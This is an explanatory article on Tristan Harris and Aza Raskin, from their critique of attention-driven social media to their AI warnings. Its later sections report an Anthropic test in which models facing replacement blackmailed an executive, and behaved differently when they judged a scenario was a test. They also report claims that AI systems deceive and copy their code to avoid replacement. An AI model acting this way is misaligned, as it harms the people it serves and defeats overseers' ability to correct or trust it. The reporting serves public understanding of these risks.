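# Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin: From Criticism of Social Media to Warnings of AI Catastrophe

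## What did Harris and Raskin say was wrong with social media, and what came of it?

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin are American technology designers who became critics of their own industry. In 2018 they and Randima Fernando, a former product manager at the chipmaker Nvidia, founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a San Francisco nonprofit that opposes products designed to capture attention. They reached their widest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film about social media. In 2023 they turned to artificial intelligence, and by 2026 they were warning of mass job loss and of AI that escapes human control.

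Harris came to the subject by studying persuasion. At Stanford University he took a course with B. J. Fogg, a psychologist whose Persuasive Technology Lab looked at how software changes behaviour. His project partner was Mike Krieger, who went on to co-found Instagram. Only one of the ten sessions dealt with the ethics of these techniques, and this troubled Harris, according to Bianca Bosker's 2016 profile in The Atlantic, *The Binge Breaker*. (Fogg told her that ethics ran through the whole curriculum.)

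In 2007 Harris launched Apture, a start-up whose software put explanatory pop-ups on news sites. A decade later, in the lecture *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), he told Stanford students that he had recruited a team of twelve with talk of helping people learn, but had sold the product to The Economist on the promise that readers would stay on its site longer. He said he could admit this gap only in a confidential circle of founders who called themselves Doubt Club. Google bought Apture in 2011, largely for its staff, and Harris joined the team behind Gmail. Much of his later criticism generalises from the difference at Apture between what the founder intended and what the customer paid for.

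Raskin led design for the Firefox browser at Mozilla and invented infinite scroll, the feature that loads more posts whenever a reader nears the bottom of a page. In 2017 he founded the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses AI to decode animal communication, so he was working with AI well before the 2023 campaign. The word "humane" in CHT's name goes back to his father, Jef Raskin, an interface expert who worked on Apple's Macintosh. Jef Raskin called an interface humane if it was "responsive to human needs and considerate of human frailties", and Harris quoted this definition in his 2019 talk *Humane*.

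### The 2013 slide deck

After about a year at Google, Harris felt burnt out and planned to leave. First he made a presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", and in February 2013 sent it to about ten colleagues. By his own account, 150 people had it open at once the next morning, and 450 later that day. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, heard about it in three meetings.

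The argument starts from an objection: surely users make their own choices? Not always, Harris answered. People have psychological weaknesses, product design can exploit them, and people then act against their better judgment. The transcript published as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing* lists five:

1. People forecast badly. A Facebook notice asks whether you want to see a photo in which a friend has tagged you. Harris thought the real question was whether you wanted to interrupt your work and spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook. He asked for designs that help users foresee that cost.
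2. Unpredictable rewards are the hardest to resist. Slot machines depend on this, and pulling down an inbox to refresh it works the same way, since sometimes there is a message and sometimes there isn't. Designers could keep such rewards to a minimum.
3. People fear missing something important. Harris contrasted an alert about a nuclear bomb with a picture of a kitten on rollerblades: users check constantly for the first and mostly get the second. He wanted products that let people disconnect with confidence.
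4. People decide differently when they pause. Frictionless scrolling removes the pause. Google already put the unhealthy snacks in its offices into jars, slightly out of sight, and Harris wanted similar speed bumps in software.
5. Stress weakens judgment. People hold their breath when they read email, he wrote, and stressed people give in to urges more easily. Products could aim for calmer states of mind.

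Harris offered few measurements for any of this. The deck is persuasive because most readers recognize the experience of losing an evening to related videos. Harris's more original argument, which follows the list, is that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so no company can stop without giving up growth. He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, where each party's sensible choice ruins something they all share.

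Harris, who had just run a start-up, said that a small ethical start-up couldn't break the trap of competition. He thought change had to come "top-down", from institutions large enough to set standards for millions. Google was large enough, since its software controlled notifications on more than half of the world's mobile phones. He proposed that it interrupt people less, batch messages into digests by default, and create a team to standardise design ethics across the company, as an existing team did for its visual style. He also thought that Google had "fortunate incentives", because it earned its money by answering searches and sending people on their way, unlike companies that needed more of their time.

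That last premise was weak even then, because Google owned YouTube, and one of the deck's own examples of bad forecasting is a person who watches related videos there until three in the morning.

Harris became Google's design ethicist after he made the deck, though many accounts, including the introduction to the published transcript, say he already held the role. In the Stanford lecture he recalled that an executive saw the presentation and offered him a corner of a lab in New York, where he gave himself the title and spent about three years on the ethics of persuasion. Nicholas Thompson of Wired gives the same order of events in *Tech is "Downgrading Humans"* (2019), but says Google gave Harris the title. Thompson adds that the company did not change its onslaught of notifications. Harris left Google in December 2015.

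### Time Well Spent and the changes of 2018

Harris had already begun to seek outside pressure. At a TEDx event in Brussels in December 2014, he introduced Time Well Spent, a campaign idea he had developed with James Williams and Joe Edelman. It asked people to judge products by their value to users rather than by minutes of use.

The slogan rested on an account of the attention economy, the market in which companies compete for users' time, mostly to sell advertising. "There's only so much attention in the world," Harris told Fortune (2018), so one company's gain is another's loss. He called the result a "race to the bottom of the brain stem," in which competition pushes platforms to exploit ever more basic impulses. In the Stanford lecture he described the race in stages. A useful product is not enough, so a company builds an unconscious habit of reaching for the phone. Rivals do the same,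 so the next company exploits social obligation, as Snapchat did, and the one after that exploits self-worth. Small decisions can advance this process. Once an app displays follower counts, its users have a reason to log in every day to see whether theirs has gone up, and competing apps need to display counts too.

Harris's remedy had also changed since 2013. "Advertising is the new coal," he said in an interview that SFist (2017) quoted, meaning that it had built up the internet economy and polluted it. When a Stanford student asked how anyone could get Snapchat to drop its streaks, the counters that reward friends for messaging each other daily, Harris replied that nobody could while the company made its money from attention. He said the way to change it was to "go up a level", to firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung that make devices and decide how apps may reach their users, or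 else to governments. He no longer thought Google's incentives were fortunate, and now counted YouTube among the businesses that depend on keeping people watching.

When Harris, Raskin and Fernando launched CHT in February 2018, tech companies were already using the campaign's language. Mark Zuckerberg had announced in January that time on Facebook should be "time well spent". In June Apple presented Screen Time, a set of tools for tracking and limiting phone use. In August, five years after the deck, Google released a Digital Wellbeing dashboard with Android 9. Harris claimed some of the credit, arguing that shared language creates pressure, but he called the changes "the tiniest baby steps".

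The best-known figure for the effect of these changes is Facebook's. In *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), the company stated that it had changed its News Feed ranking in 2018 to favour meaningful interactions over viral videos, and that this cut use by 50 million hours a day. But Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel's 2018 Guardian essay, *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, traces the same figure, a fall of about 5%, to Facebook's results for the last quarter of 2017, so earlier adjustments to the feed must have produced it. The figure also measures only time spent, not whether users were better off. Nor is it evidence for Screen Time or Digital Wellbeing, which did not yet exist and which work differently, by showing people how much time they spend and leaving the feed unchanged.

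Tarnoff and Weigel made the most serious objection of the period, which was that the whole approach was mistaken. They argued that the industry's main problem was that a few corporations own the infrastructure of social life and run it for profit. Better design would not change that ownership. It would also let a small group of designers, who speak of users as patients or as reptilian brains, decide what is good for people. They gave the example of an autistic child who stares at a screen because it lets him tolerate company, and for whom heavy use may be a lifeline.

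They also explained how Facebook could adopt the slogan and still make money. The company computes a "coefficient" for each pair of users, an estimate of closeness based on their likes, profile views and messages. It uses this to rank posts and target advertisements. An hour of chatting with friends yields more of this data than an hour of viral video, so Facebook could lose some of its users' time and earn more from the rest. Revenue in the first quarter of 2018 was $11.97 billion, nearly $600 million above Wall Street's estimates. One good quarter doesn't prove that the new ranking paid for itself, but it fits poorly with Harris's model, in which a platform's value rises and falls with the amount of attention it takes.

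### "Human downgrading" and the appeal to Congress

Harris came to find "time well spent" too mild. He largely withdrew from public view for about a year and covered his office walls with paper as he looked for better words. In February 2019 he and Raskin settled on "human downgrading", a term for addiction, distraction, isolation, polarisation and false news as one system of harms that reinforce each other. In their account, shorter attention spans favour cruder messages, which provoke outrage, which makes agreement harder. Later evidence bears on the separate question of whether social media caused these harms.

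Harris presented the idea in April 2019 to an invited audience of about 300 at a San Francisco jazz hall. He argued that people were watching for the moment when technology would exceed human strengths, take their jobs and become smarter than they are, but had missed an earlier moment, when it overwhelms human weaknesses. This argument links the campaign to the later one on AI. He drew it from performing magic as a child, where he learned that a magician doesn't need to be cleverer than the audience, only to know where its attention fails. He repeated the argument in June in his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

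Harris had voiced an early version of this idea in 2017, when he told the Stanford students about a thought experiment popular among AI safety researchers, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. He said this had "basically already happened". Facebook and YouTube had given their ranking systems the goal of holding attention, he argued, and those systems were steering two billion people and couldn't be switched off without wrecking the companies' business. By 2019 he was comparing YouTube's model of each user to a voodoo doll. He said YouTube builds the model from the user's clicks, tries out videos on it, and shows the user whichever one it predicts will hold them longest. He cited a YouTube executive's figure that recommendations drive 70% of viewing.

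The argument is clever because it doesn't require a system to be generally intelligent to do damage, only to predict people well enough to steer them. Its strength depends on how far prediction amounts to control, and a 70% share of viewing doesn't settle that, since some of those viewers got what they wanted. The Verge (2019), citing Thompson, reported a rude version of this objection from an unnamed executive at one of the big platforms. He complained that Harris treated people as pawns and designers as all-powerful, and that Harris would presumably accuse a restaurant of adding flavour to bring its customers back.

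Harris answered that a restaurant doesn't hold its customers' secrets. He told the senators that Google and Facebook know more compromising things about their users than a therapist, lawyer or priest does, and sell third parties the power to influence them. The law requires lawyers and others in positions of trust to act in their clients' interest, and he wanted platforms to have the same fiduciary duty. This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well, since the duty would restrict companies rather than users, but it doesn't show that platforms steer users as strongly as he claimed.

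The testimony also shows how his approach had changed since the deck. He said he had tried to change Google from the inside and failed because companies lack the right incentives, and that only outside pressure from lawmakers, shareholders and the media had worked. In December 2019 he proposed a "downgrading tax" in The New York Times. As *Are Our Brains Really No Match for Our Technology* summarises it, the tax would rise with users' time and engagement until selling attention became prohibitively expensive, and would pay for public education and journalism. He testified again at a House hearing on online deception in January 2020, and before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in April 2021.

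These proposals answer part of what Tarnoff and Weigel had said. In the April talk Harris mocked the idea that grey screens and muted notifications could solve the problem, comparing them to banning straws in response to climate change. But he also said that only about a thousand people needed to change what they were doing, and that many of them were in the room. Axios, in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019), described the audience as mostly academics, nonprofit leaders and longtime critics, while Longreads, in *Can Tech Become Ethical If It Learns to Be Mindful First* (2019), listed co-founders of Pinterest and Apple and vice-presidents of Google and Facebook. One attendee found the event deeply offensive because it put the voices of designers and engineers at the centre. Ben Tauber, a former head of the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in California,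 suggested that if a handful of people held this much power, it was worth trying to change them. He may be right, but neither changing a thousand people's minds nor imposing a duty of loyalty and a tax would change who owns the platforms.

### *The Social Dilemma*

*The Social Dilemma* brought the argument to people who don't read Senate testimony. Jeff Orlowski, who had made documentaries about melting glaciers and dying coral, directed it after conversations with Harris and CHT. Harris is the main interviewee, and Raskin and Fernando also appear. Netflix released the film in September 2020, and 38 million households watched it in the first 28 days. It won two Emmy awards. *Tristan Harris*, a 2026 speaker biography from the Milken Institute, puts the audience at over 150 million people in 190 countries, but that figure is promotional and counts people rather than households.

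The film alternates its interviews with a drama about a family. An actor plays the algorithms as three men in a control room, who watch a teenage boy and choose what will draw him back to his phone. Belinda Barnet and Diana Bossio, in *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (2020), found this simplistic and a little creepy. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma Is a Half Missed Opportunity* argues more sharply that viewers may not realise until late in the film, if at all, that the men stand for software. Ranking systems have no intentions, and giving them faces suggests a conspiracy, when Harris's own theory needs only competition and a badly chosen goal. An interviewer made a similar point to Harris, that the drama was part of the problem the film described. The columnist John Naughton defended the device in The Guardian, arguing that critics need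 some way to show people an experiment that they can't see while they are inside it. That is a fair reason to dramatise the process, but it hardly justifies showing it as a plot by three men.

Barnet and Bossio also objected that the film gives no immediately useful answers. The end credits do advise viewers to turn off notifications, never accept a recommended video, and set family rules for phones. Most of this advice is the kind of personal fix that Harris had ridiculed the year before.

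Facebook published a two-page, seven-point reply that accused the film of burying "the substance in sensationalism", and of relying on people who had left the industry years earlier while ignoring current staff and experts who disagreed. It said that its product teams had no incentive to build features that increase time spent, and that polarisation is older than Facebook. It also said its systems had found over 94% of the hate speech it removed in the second quarter of 2020 before any user reported it. That figure leaves out hate speech Facebook never removed, so it doesn't show how much Facebook missed. Harris had already answered the claim about incentives when he used Apture to show that a team can sincerely pursue one goal while the business makes its money from another.

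Social Media Today took the reply as a sign that the film had worried Facebook. It also thought most reviews had been highly critical, though Rotten Tomatoes counted 85% of 66 reviews as favourable.

Facebook's complaint about out-of-date witnesses was reasonable in 2020. It became much weaker a year later, when Frances Haugen, a product manager who had just left the company, made its internal research public. Harris and Raskin recorded a long interview with her for their podcast.

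## Why did they turn to AI in 2023, and what did they argue?

Harris dates the change to January 2023. In March 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that he and Raskin had both received calls that month from people inside AI laboratories. The callers said a big jump in capabilities was coming, by which they meant GPT-4, OpenAI's next large language model (an AI system trained to predict text). They also said the race between companies was out of control and somebody had to alert Washington and the public. Harris says he asked why the people already working on AI safety didn't "have this handled", and admits he wasn't really following AI at the time.

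By his account, the pair then interviewed a hundred people and condensed the interviews into a presentation, "The AI Dilemma". They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco to national security officials, journalists and other contacts, many of whom knew them from *The Social Dilemma*. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the web page accompanying the recording, describes the aim as closing the gap between what the public hears from chief executives and what people close to the risks were telling CHT.

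This account comes from Tristan Harris and Raskin themselves. Harris doesn't name the callers, and the details have become more specific over time. In the talk, he said it was like getting a call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944, then explained that Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people. In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, which The Singju Post transcribed, the people they interviewed are "the top 100 people in AI". The basic account is plausible, since GPT-4 did appear within days of the recorded talk. But people who call a well-known critic to raise an alarm aren't a representative sample of their field, and much of the talk relies on what such people told them.

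### The argument of "The AI Dilemma"

In the version recorded on 9 March 2023, Harris and Raskin started from three rules of technology. First, a new technology creates new responsibilities, which the law may take years to recognise. Their example was privacy. Americans, they said, needed no legal right to it until mass-produced cameras appeared, and the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent one more or less from scratch. Second, if the technology confers power, it starts a race. Third, if the competitors don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because none of them can stop it alone.

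Harris and Raskin used social media as their example, calling it society's "first contact" with AI, meaning the systems that rank the feeds. Harris said humanity lost that encounter. People had talked about benefits, such as giving everyone a voice, and had complained about problems such as addiction and disinformation one at a time, but had missed the competition for attention behind it all. By the time they noticed, social media had become "entangled" with society. A teenager without an Instagram or Snapchat account lost touch with friends, journalists needed Twitter to reach readers, and election campaigns ran through the platforms. Regulators could no longer change the business without disturbing everything that depended on it.

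"Second contact" was the encounter with AI that generates content, and Harris and Raskin thought there was still time to act. They gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that developers couldn't predict what their models would be able to do. Since 2017, researchers in vision, speech and text had converged on a single design, the transformer, which treats images, sound and computer code as kinds of language. An advance in one field therefore now helped the others. As the models grew, they gained abilities that nobody had planned, such as answering questions in Persian after learning to answer them only in English.

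The other reason was how quickly companies were releasing AI. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram had taken two and a half years. Microsoft was putting a chatbot into the Windows taskbar. Snapchat had just pinned one to the top of its users' chat lists, and when Raskin posed as a 13-year-old about to go away with someone 18 years older, the chatbot encouraged him. Harris added that people building AI outnumbered those working on its safety by 30 to one.

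### How far the comparison holds

Language models do fit the pattern the three rules describe. Some of the same companies, each afraid of losing the market to a rival, were releasing products to hundreds of millions of people before anyone knew the effects. This part of the argument depends only on competition rewarding whoever ships first, not on how a chatbot works or whether it resembles a feed.

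The comparison is weaker on how the harm comes about. Harris had clearly traced social media's harms to ranking systems whose goal was to hold attention. In the talk, he said the new models were "not even optimizing for anything particularly." The dangers he and Raskin went on to list were automated hacking, blackmail, voice-cloning scams and tailored propaganda. All of these involve people misusing a capable tool to hurt others, which requires a different remedy from a badly chosen goal. For example, giving up advertising would not stop a company's model from writing phishing emails.

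One danger Harris and Raskin had in mind closely resembles the problem they had criticized in social media. In a "race to intimacy," chatbot makers compete to become the user's closest relationship, again with the goal of holding on to the user.

Two other steps need more support than Harris and Raskin gave them. They took for granted that social media had caused the long list of harms under first contact, from shortened attention spans to the breakdown of democracy, and researchers dispute much of that. They also inferred from entanglement that society should act early. This is the most useful idea in the talk, since rules are easier to impose before schools and employers depend on a product. But people also know least about which rules they need at that stage, and Harris and Raskin said they didn't have the answers.

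### The apocalypse they set aside

The talk was narrower than its reputation suggests. "It's not the AGI apocalypse," Harris told the audience, referring to artificial general intelligence. Raskin explained that this meant AI becoming smarter than humans across the board, starting to improve itself, and granting some wish in a way that kills everyone. He called it a real concern, but not the one they had come to discuss. Harris said they weren't talking about job losses either. He and Raskin named the new models "Gollems", after the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore, but he said they weren't claiming that the models were "agentic", with minds and goals of their own.

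They didn't keep to this strictly. Raskin later argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it can help make stronger AI, which is most of the self-improvement story he had set aside earlier. More importantly, Harris had opened by saying that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they can't control AI. He compared this to boarding a plane that half of its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing. He repeated the figure near the end, and CHT put it first in its list of takeaways.

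The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. It asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. Of those who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and a quarter gave it zero.

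Harris's wording, though, follows a separate question. AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of this group gave 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 162 people answered the question. It also covers the same questions in a larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

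| Question | Year | Answers | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2022 | 559 | 48% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2023 | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment through failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | at least half |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment through failure to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 51% |

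Harris therefore reported a real result, but he left out disempowerment and referred to 162 respondents only as "AI researchers". Raskin used the other question when Lester Holt interviewed him for NBC that month. In a partial transcript of the broadcast, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Raskin answers "I don't know!" when Holt asks for his own view of the risk.

The small sample drew the most criticism. The journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris for relying on one question in an unreviewed survey with around 150 responses. "Don't trust one survey," he replied, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). Weeks later he, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same survey and plane analogy in an essay for The New York Times.

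The Daily Beast added that only 3% of the experts contacted had answered the question "at all", which implied that the rest had declined. The share is nearer 4%, and most of the experts never saw the question. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group shows each question to a random fraction of participants so that it can ask more questions overall. A random sample of 162 can represent the 738 participants fairly well, give or take about eight percentage points, and the 2023 survey found a similar result with four times as many answers.

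A better reason for doubt is that about 83% of those contacted in 2022 never took part, and only 73% of participants finished. (Grace's defence on this point uses the 2023 completion rate, 95%.) If everyone who dropped out before the general question would have put the risk below 10%, the 48% would fall to about 36%, which is still a lot of researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might also be skewed towards alarm. Grace replies that the invitations didn't mention risk, and that participants who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

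The answers are harder to interpret. In 2022 the median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, which can't be right because the second includes the first. AI Impacts attributed this to noise, or to the fact that a more specific story can seem more likely. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, and cite a study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The researchers' estimates aren't necessarily better or worse than the superforecasters'. The survey is evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't establish that the risk is 10%.

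The plane analogy is misleading because aircraft engineers judge a machine that exists, using test results and crash records, whereas the researchers were guessing about future systems that nobody had built. The product the public was using in March 2023 was ChatGPT. Noah Giansiracusa, a professor who himself writes about the risks of AI, called the analogy "wildly misleading".

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon" in 2025. More recent studies cover different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. The study counts losses of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm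 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result supports Harris's 2023 description of the general mood, but not the number he gave.

### Slower release, not slower research

Harris and Raskin's main request was modest. They wanted companies to slow the release of large language models to the public, as distinct from research and training. "This is not about stopping the research," Harris said. He compared public release to above-ground nuclear testing, which governments had restricted by treaty. He wanted AI companies to have to show that their products are safe before people use them, as makers of drugs and aircraft do.

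Raskin relayed two further proposals. Companies would check the identity of anyone given access to a new model, as banks do with new customers. Developers would be liable for the damage their models caused, much as a parent pays for what a child breaks in a supermarket. He gave the example of a model that Facebook had released to researchers 13 days earlier, which somebody had leaked to the message board 4chan within days. Under the second proposal, Facebook would be liable for what people then did with it.

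The pair also wanted a televised discussion among the heads of the AI laboratories, safety experts and civic figures. They modeled the idea on the panel that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. Harris conceded that AI would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because it needs no uranium and the knowledge of how to build it spreads like knowledge of calculus.

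These measures suit the dangers described in the middle of the talk. Identity checks make scams harder, and a duty to test first might have kept Snapchat's chatbot away from 13-year-olds. The measures do much less to reduce the risk described by the extinction statistic. If the fear is a system that nobody can control, a laboratory that keeps researching at full speed in private may still build one. It is also not obvious that release and research can be separated so neatly. Harris pointed out that only large companies could afford the billion-dollar computing clusters that research now required, and those companies expect their products to help pay for them.

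Harris argued that reckless release would itself make the United States lose to China, because a society that can't agree on what is real can't govern itself. He and Raskin said that the Chinese government considered language models unsafe, as it couldn't stop them from discussing Tiananmen Square, and that it wasn't offering them to its public. Raskin added that Chinese developers tended to follow American ones and learned most from openly released models, so slower releases would hold them back too. Harris said that American export controls were already holding them back, so the United States could release less and still keep a lead in research.

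The argument about open models is the strongest of these, but it applies only to models whose files anyone can download. ChatGPT, their main example of hasty release, was kept on its company's own servers, which gave competitors far less to copy. Their point about Chinese caution described only current policy, which Beijing could change at any time.

Within weeks, Harris went from exempting AI research to supporting a much larger demand, that part of it stop. On 22 March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and for a government moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree quickly. The Daily Beast names Harris among the signatories, along with Harari and Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee. The proposal in the talk would have let a laboratory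 train a successor to GPT-4 as long as it kept the result in-house. The letter would have stopped that training but still let the laboratory put GPT-4 into its products. The two proposals could be combined, and the letter better matches a fear of losing control.

### The charge of panic

Steven Levy of Wired heard the presentation in New York and responded with an article called "How to Start an AI Panic". He argued that companies should be thoughtful about rolling out AI, but that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". According to the Daily Beast, he compared the rhetoric to that of *The Social Dilemma*, which reminded him of *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film that wildly exaggerated the dangers of cannabis. His complaint about the presentation is hard to answer, because Harris opened with the apocalypse and disowned it a few minutes later. Levy barely challenged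 the case for slower release, and he seems to have had some sympathy with it.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book on the backlash against technology companies, went further in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. She argued that when Sam Altman of OpenAI calls AI frightening, he is at least advertising a real product. She considered the worst offenders to be those "whose AI panic is their product", as well as their career and income, and she included Harris among them, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had written that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. CHT's page for the talk does end with an appeal for donations, but so do most charities' pages, and a financial motive wouldn't make the warning false. Pairing Harris with Yudkowsky is also unfair, since Harris and Raskin had asked for slower product launches. Techdirt has a stronger case that Harris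 used analogies, above all the one with nuclear weapons, as a substitute for evidence.

The Daily Beast described their turn to AI as opportunism. It said that people who had made their names attacking social media saw AI doomsayers getting the attention and "hastily adjusted their messaging to compete." But the article dates the talk "The AI Dilemma" to a month after the open letter, when it came about two weeks before. Harris and Raskin helped start that spring's wave of alarm, so they can't have been catching up with it.

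Raskin had acknowledged AI's benefits at the start of the talk, where he mentioned his own older work using AI to study animal communication. He said he loved much of what AI could do and had recently used ChatGPT to make himself a Spanish tutor in about 15 minutes. He and Harris weren't denying that "incredible positives" would come of it. Harris closed the talk by predicting new medical discoveries, but argued that the dangers could undermine all the other benefits. That May he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that he would turn down even a cure for cancer if it also released "some demon into the world". Few people would disagree with that, but companies in 2023 seldom faced such a stark choice. They usually had to decide which model to release, to whom, and after how much testing.

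## How did their warning and their demands change after 2023?

In September 2023 Harris argued about the release of AI models in front of the executives who decide whether to release them. Senator Chuck Schumer had invited the heads of the largest technology companies and some of their critics to the first of his AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators listened to outsiders. The Washington Post reported that Harris told attendees CHT had needed only $800 and a few hours to remove the safety controls from Llama 2, a model that Meta lets people download. He said the altered model then explained how to make a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such instructions on the internet.

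Harris and Zuckerberg were answering different questions. Harris had evidence that a company's safeguards don't survive once it releases a model for download, but he hadn't shown that the instructions worked or that they would help someone who already had a search engine. Zuckerberg's reply, however, covered only the models of 2023, and it gets weaker as models learn more than a search turns up. Meta also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

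### The narrow path

In his talk at the TED conference in Vancouver on 9 April 2025, Harris made open models half of a larger argument. In *The Narrow Path* (2025), CHT's edited text of the talk, he calls social media a "totally preventable societal catastrophe". He said people had dreamed about what the technology made possible and paid too little attention to what was probable. He then described two probable outcomes for AI.

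Harris warns of two outcomes, chaos and dystopia. In the first, developers release powerful AI to everyone with few restrictions, which spreads the ability to fake evidence, break into computers and engineer pathogens. In the second, governments try to prevent chaos by confining AI to a few companies, which then gain wealth and power that nobody can check. Summify, a site that condenses videos, lists the same two outcomes in its summary of a later interview. On Harris's "narrow path" between them, people and institutions hold only as much power as they can take responsibility for.

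This corrected a weakness in the 2023 programme. Identity checks and slower releases guard against chaos, but they leave the strongest systems with companies Harris distrusts. Video Highlight's *Is AI Apocalypse Inevitable?* lists measures that address this second danger too, though they are small compared with the outcomes he described: protecting whistleblowers from financial ruin when they report a company, and educating the public about surveillance.

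### Rogue AI moves to the centre

In 2023 Harris had set aside the possibility of AI with goals of its own. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that AI systems were "already doing all the rogue sci-fi stuff", such as blackmail, deception and copying their own code to avoid replacement. In the interview, published as The Diary Of A CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris also said he hadn't thought AI was worth worrying about at all until two or three years earlier.

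By March 2026 Harris was warning of more dangers. He told The Great Simplification that employers would dismiss workers and pay five or six AI companies for the labour instead, so the same process would eliminate jobs and concentrate power. He also warned about surveillance, because a language model can summarise every call, photo and message on a phone, and he asked how citizens with no secrets could ever check their government. The most extreme danger he described was losing control of systems that are better than people at hacking, military strategy and making money. The following month, on CHT's podcast, he divided the world into those who want an "anti-human machine" and those who want a "pro human future".

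Most of Harris's evidence for loss of control comes from laboratory tests. He most often cites one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in 2025. Its researchers gave a model control of email at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him. Harris told Bartlett that all the leading models did so between 79% and 96% of the time.

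Anthropic's report, *Agentic Misalignment*, gives rates in that range for five of the 16 models tested. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Harris thought xAI's figure might be 96%. Some models resorted to blackmail far less often, including OpenAI's o3, which did so in 9% of runs in an adapted version of the scenario.

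The experiment shows that a model can work out a harmful plan that nobody suggested and carry it out despite its safety training, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and had placed the secret where it would find it. The models were probably not just playing along with an obvious test, because Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it stated that it was a test. This difference is a problem for anyone who relies on testing. Harris went on to say that everything the AI companies now build is uncontrollable, which is too strong. The result shows that developers can't guarantee good behaviour, which is a serious but smaller problem.

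Harris was still citing such tests in autumn 2026. FOX News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026) introduces an interview in which he discussed recent tests that "went rogue". He recorded the interview after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a collective effort to slow development, while members of the Trump administration questioned why the warnings had come so close to the midterm elections. In 2023 Harris could only relay what unnamed insiders feared, but in TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026), he says new evidence and tests had frightened the chief executives of AI companies.

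### Why the companies race

In his criticism of social media, Harris attributed the companies' behavior to a single motive, advertising revenue. He thinks AI companies want more than profit from chatbots. He told Bartlett that an advance in rocketry doesn't help biology, but an advance in general intelligence helps every field at once, so the companies expect whoever achieves it first to lead in business, science and war. He summed up their belief as "first dominate intelligence and use that to dominate everything else". He says they concentrate on programming because an AI that can program can also do AI research, and so build its successor.

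To the people in the race, job losses and security risks look small next to such a prize, particularly if each believes that a worse person will otherwise win. Harris thinks they can excuse almost anything because the stakes are so high, not because they are indifferent to humanity.

Harris also described a motive he called religious. He said a chief executive might imagine three outcomes: he controls an obedient AI and rules the world, he loses control of a benevolent AI that runs things tolerably well, or the AI kills everyone and he is the man who built humanity's successor. Even the third offers him some consolation. Harris argued that rivals could agree to limit nuclear weapons because nobody sees any consolation in nuclear war. He offered little evidence for this religious motive. He quoted a friend's report of interviews with people at the top of AI companies, and repeated a story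 he had heard about an unnamed co-founder who would accept a 20% chance of extinction for an 80% chance of utopia. He also said that OpenAI's stated mission is to replace all human economic labour, but its charter gives the mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and defines the term as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

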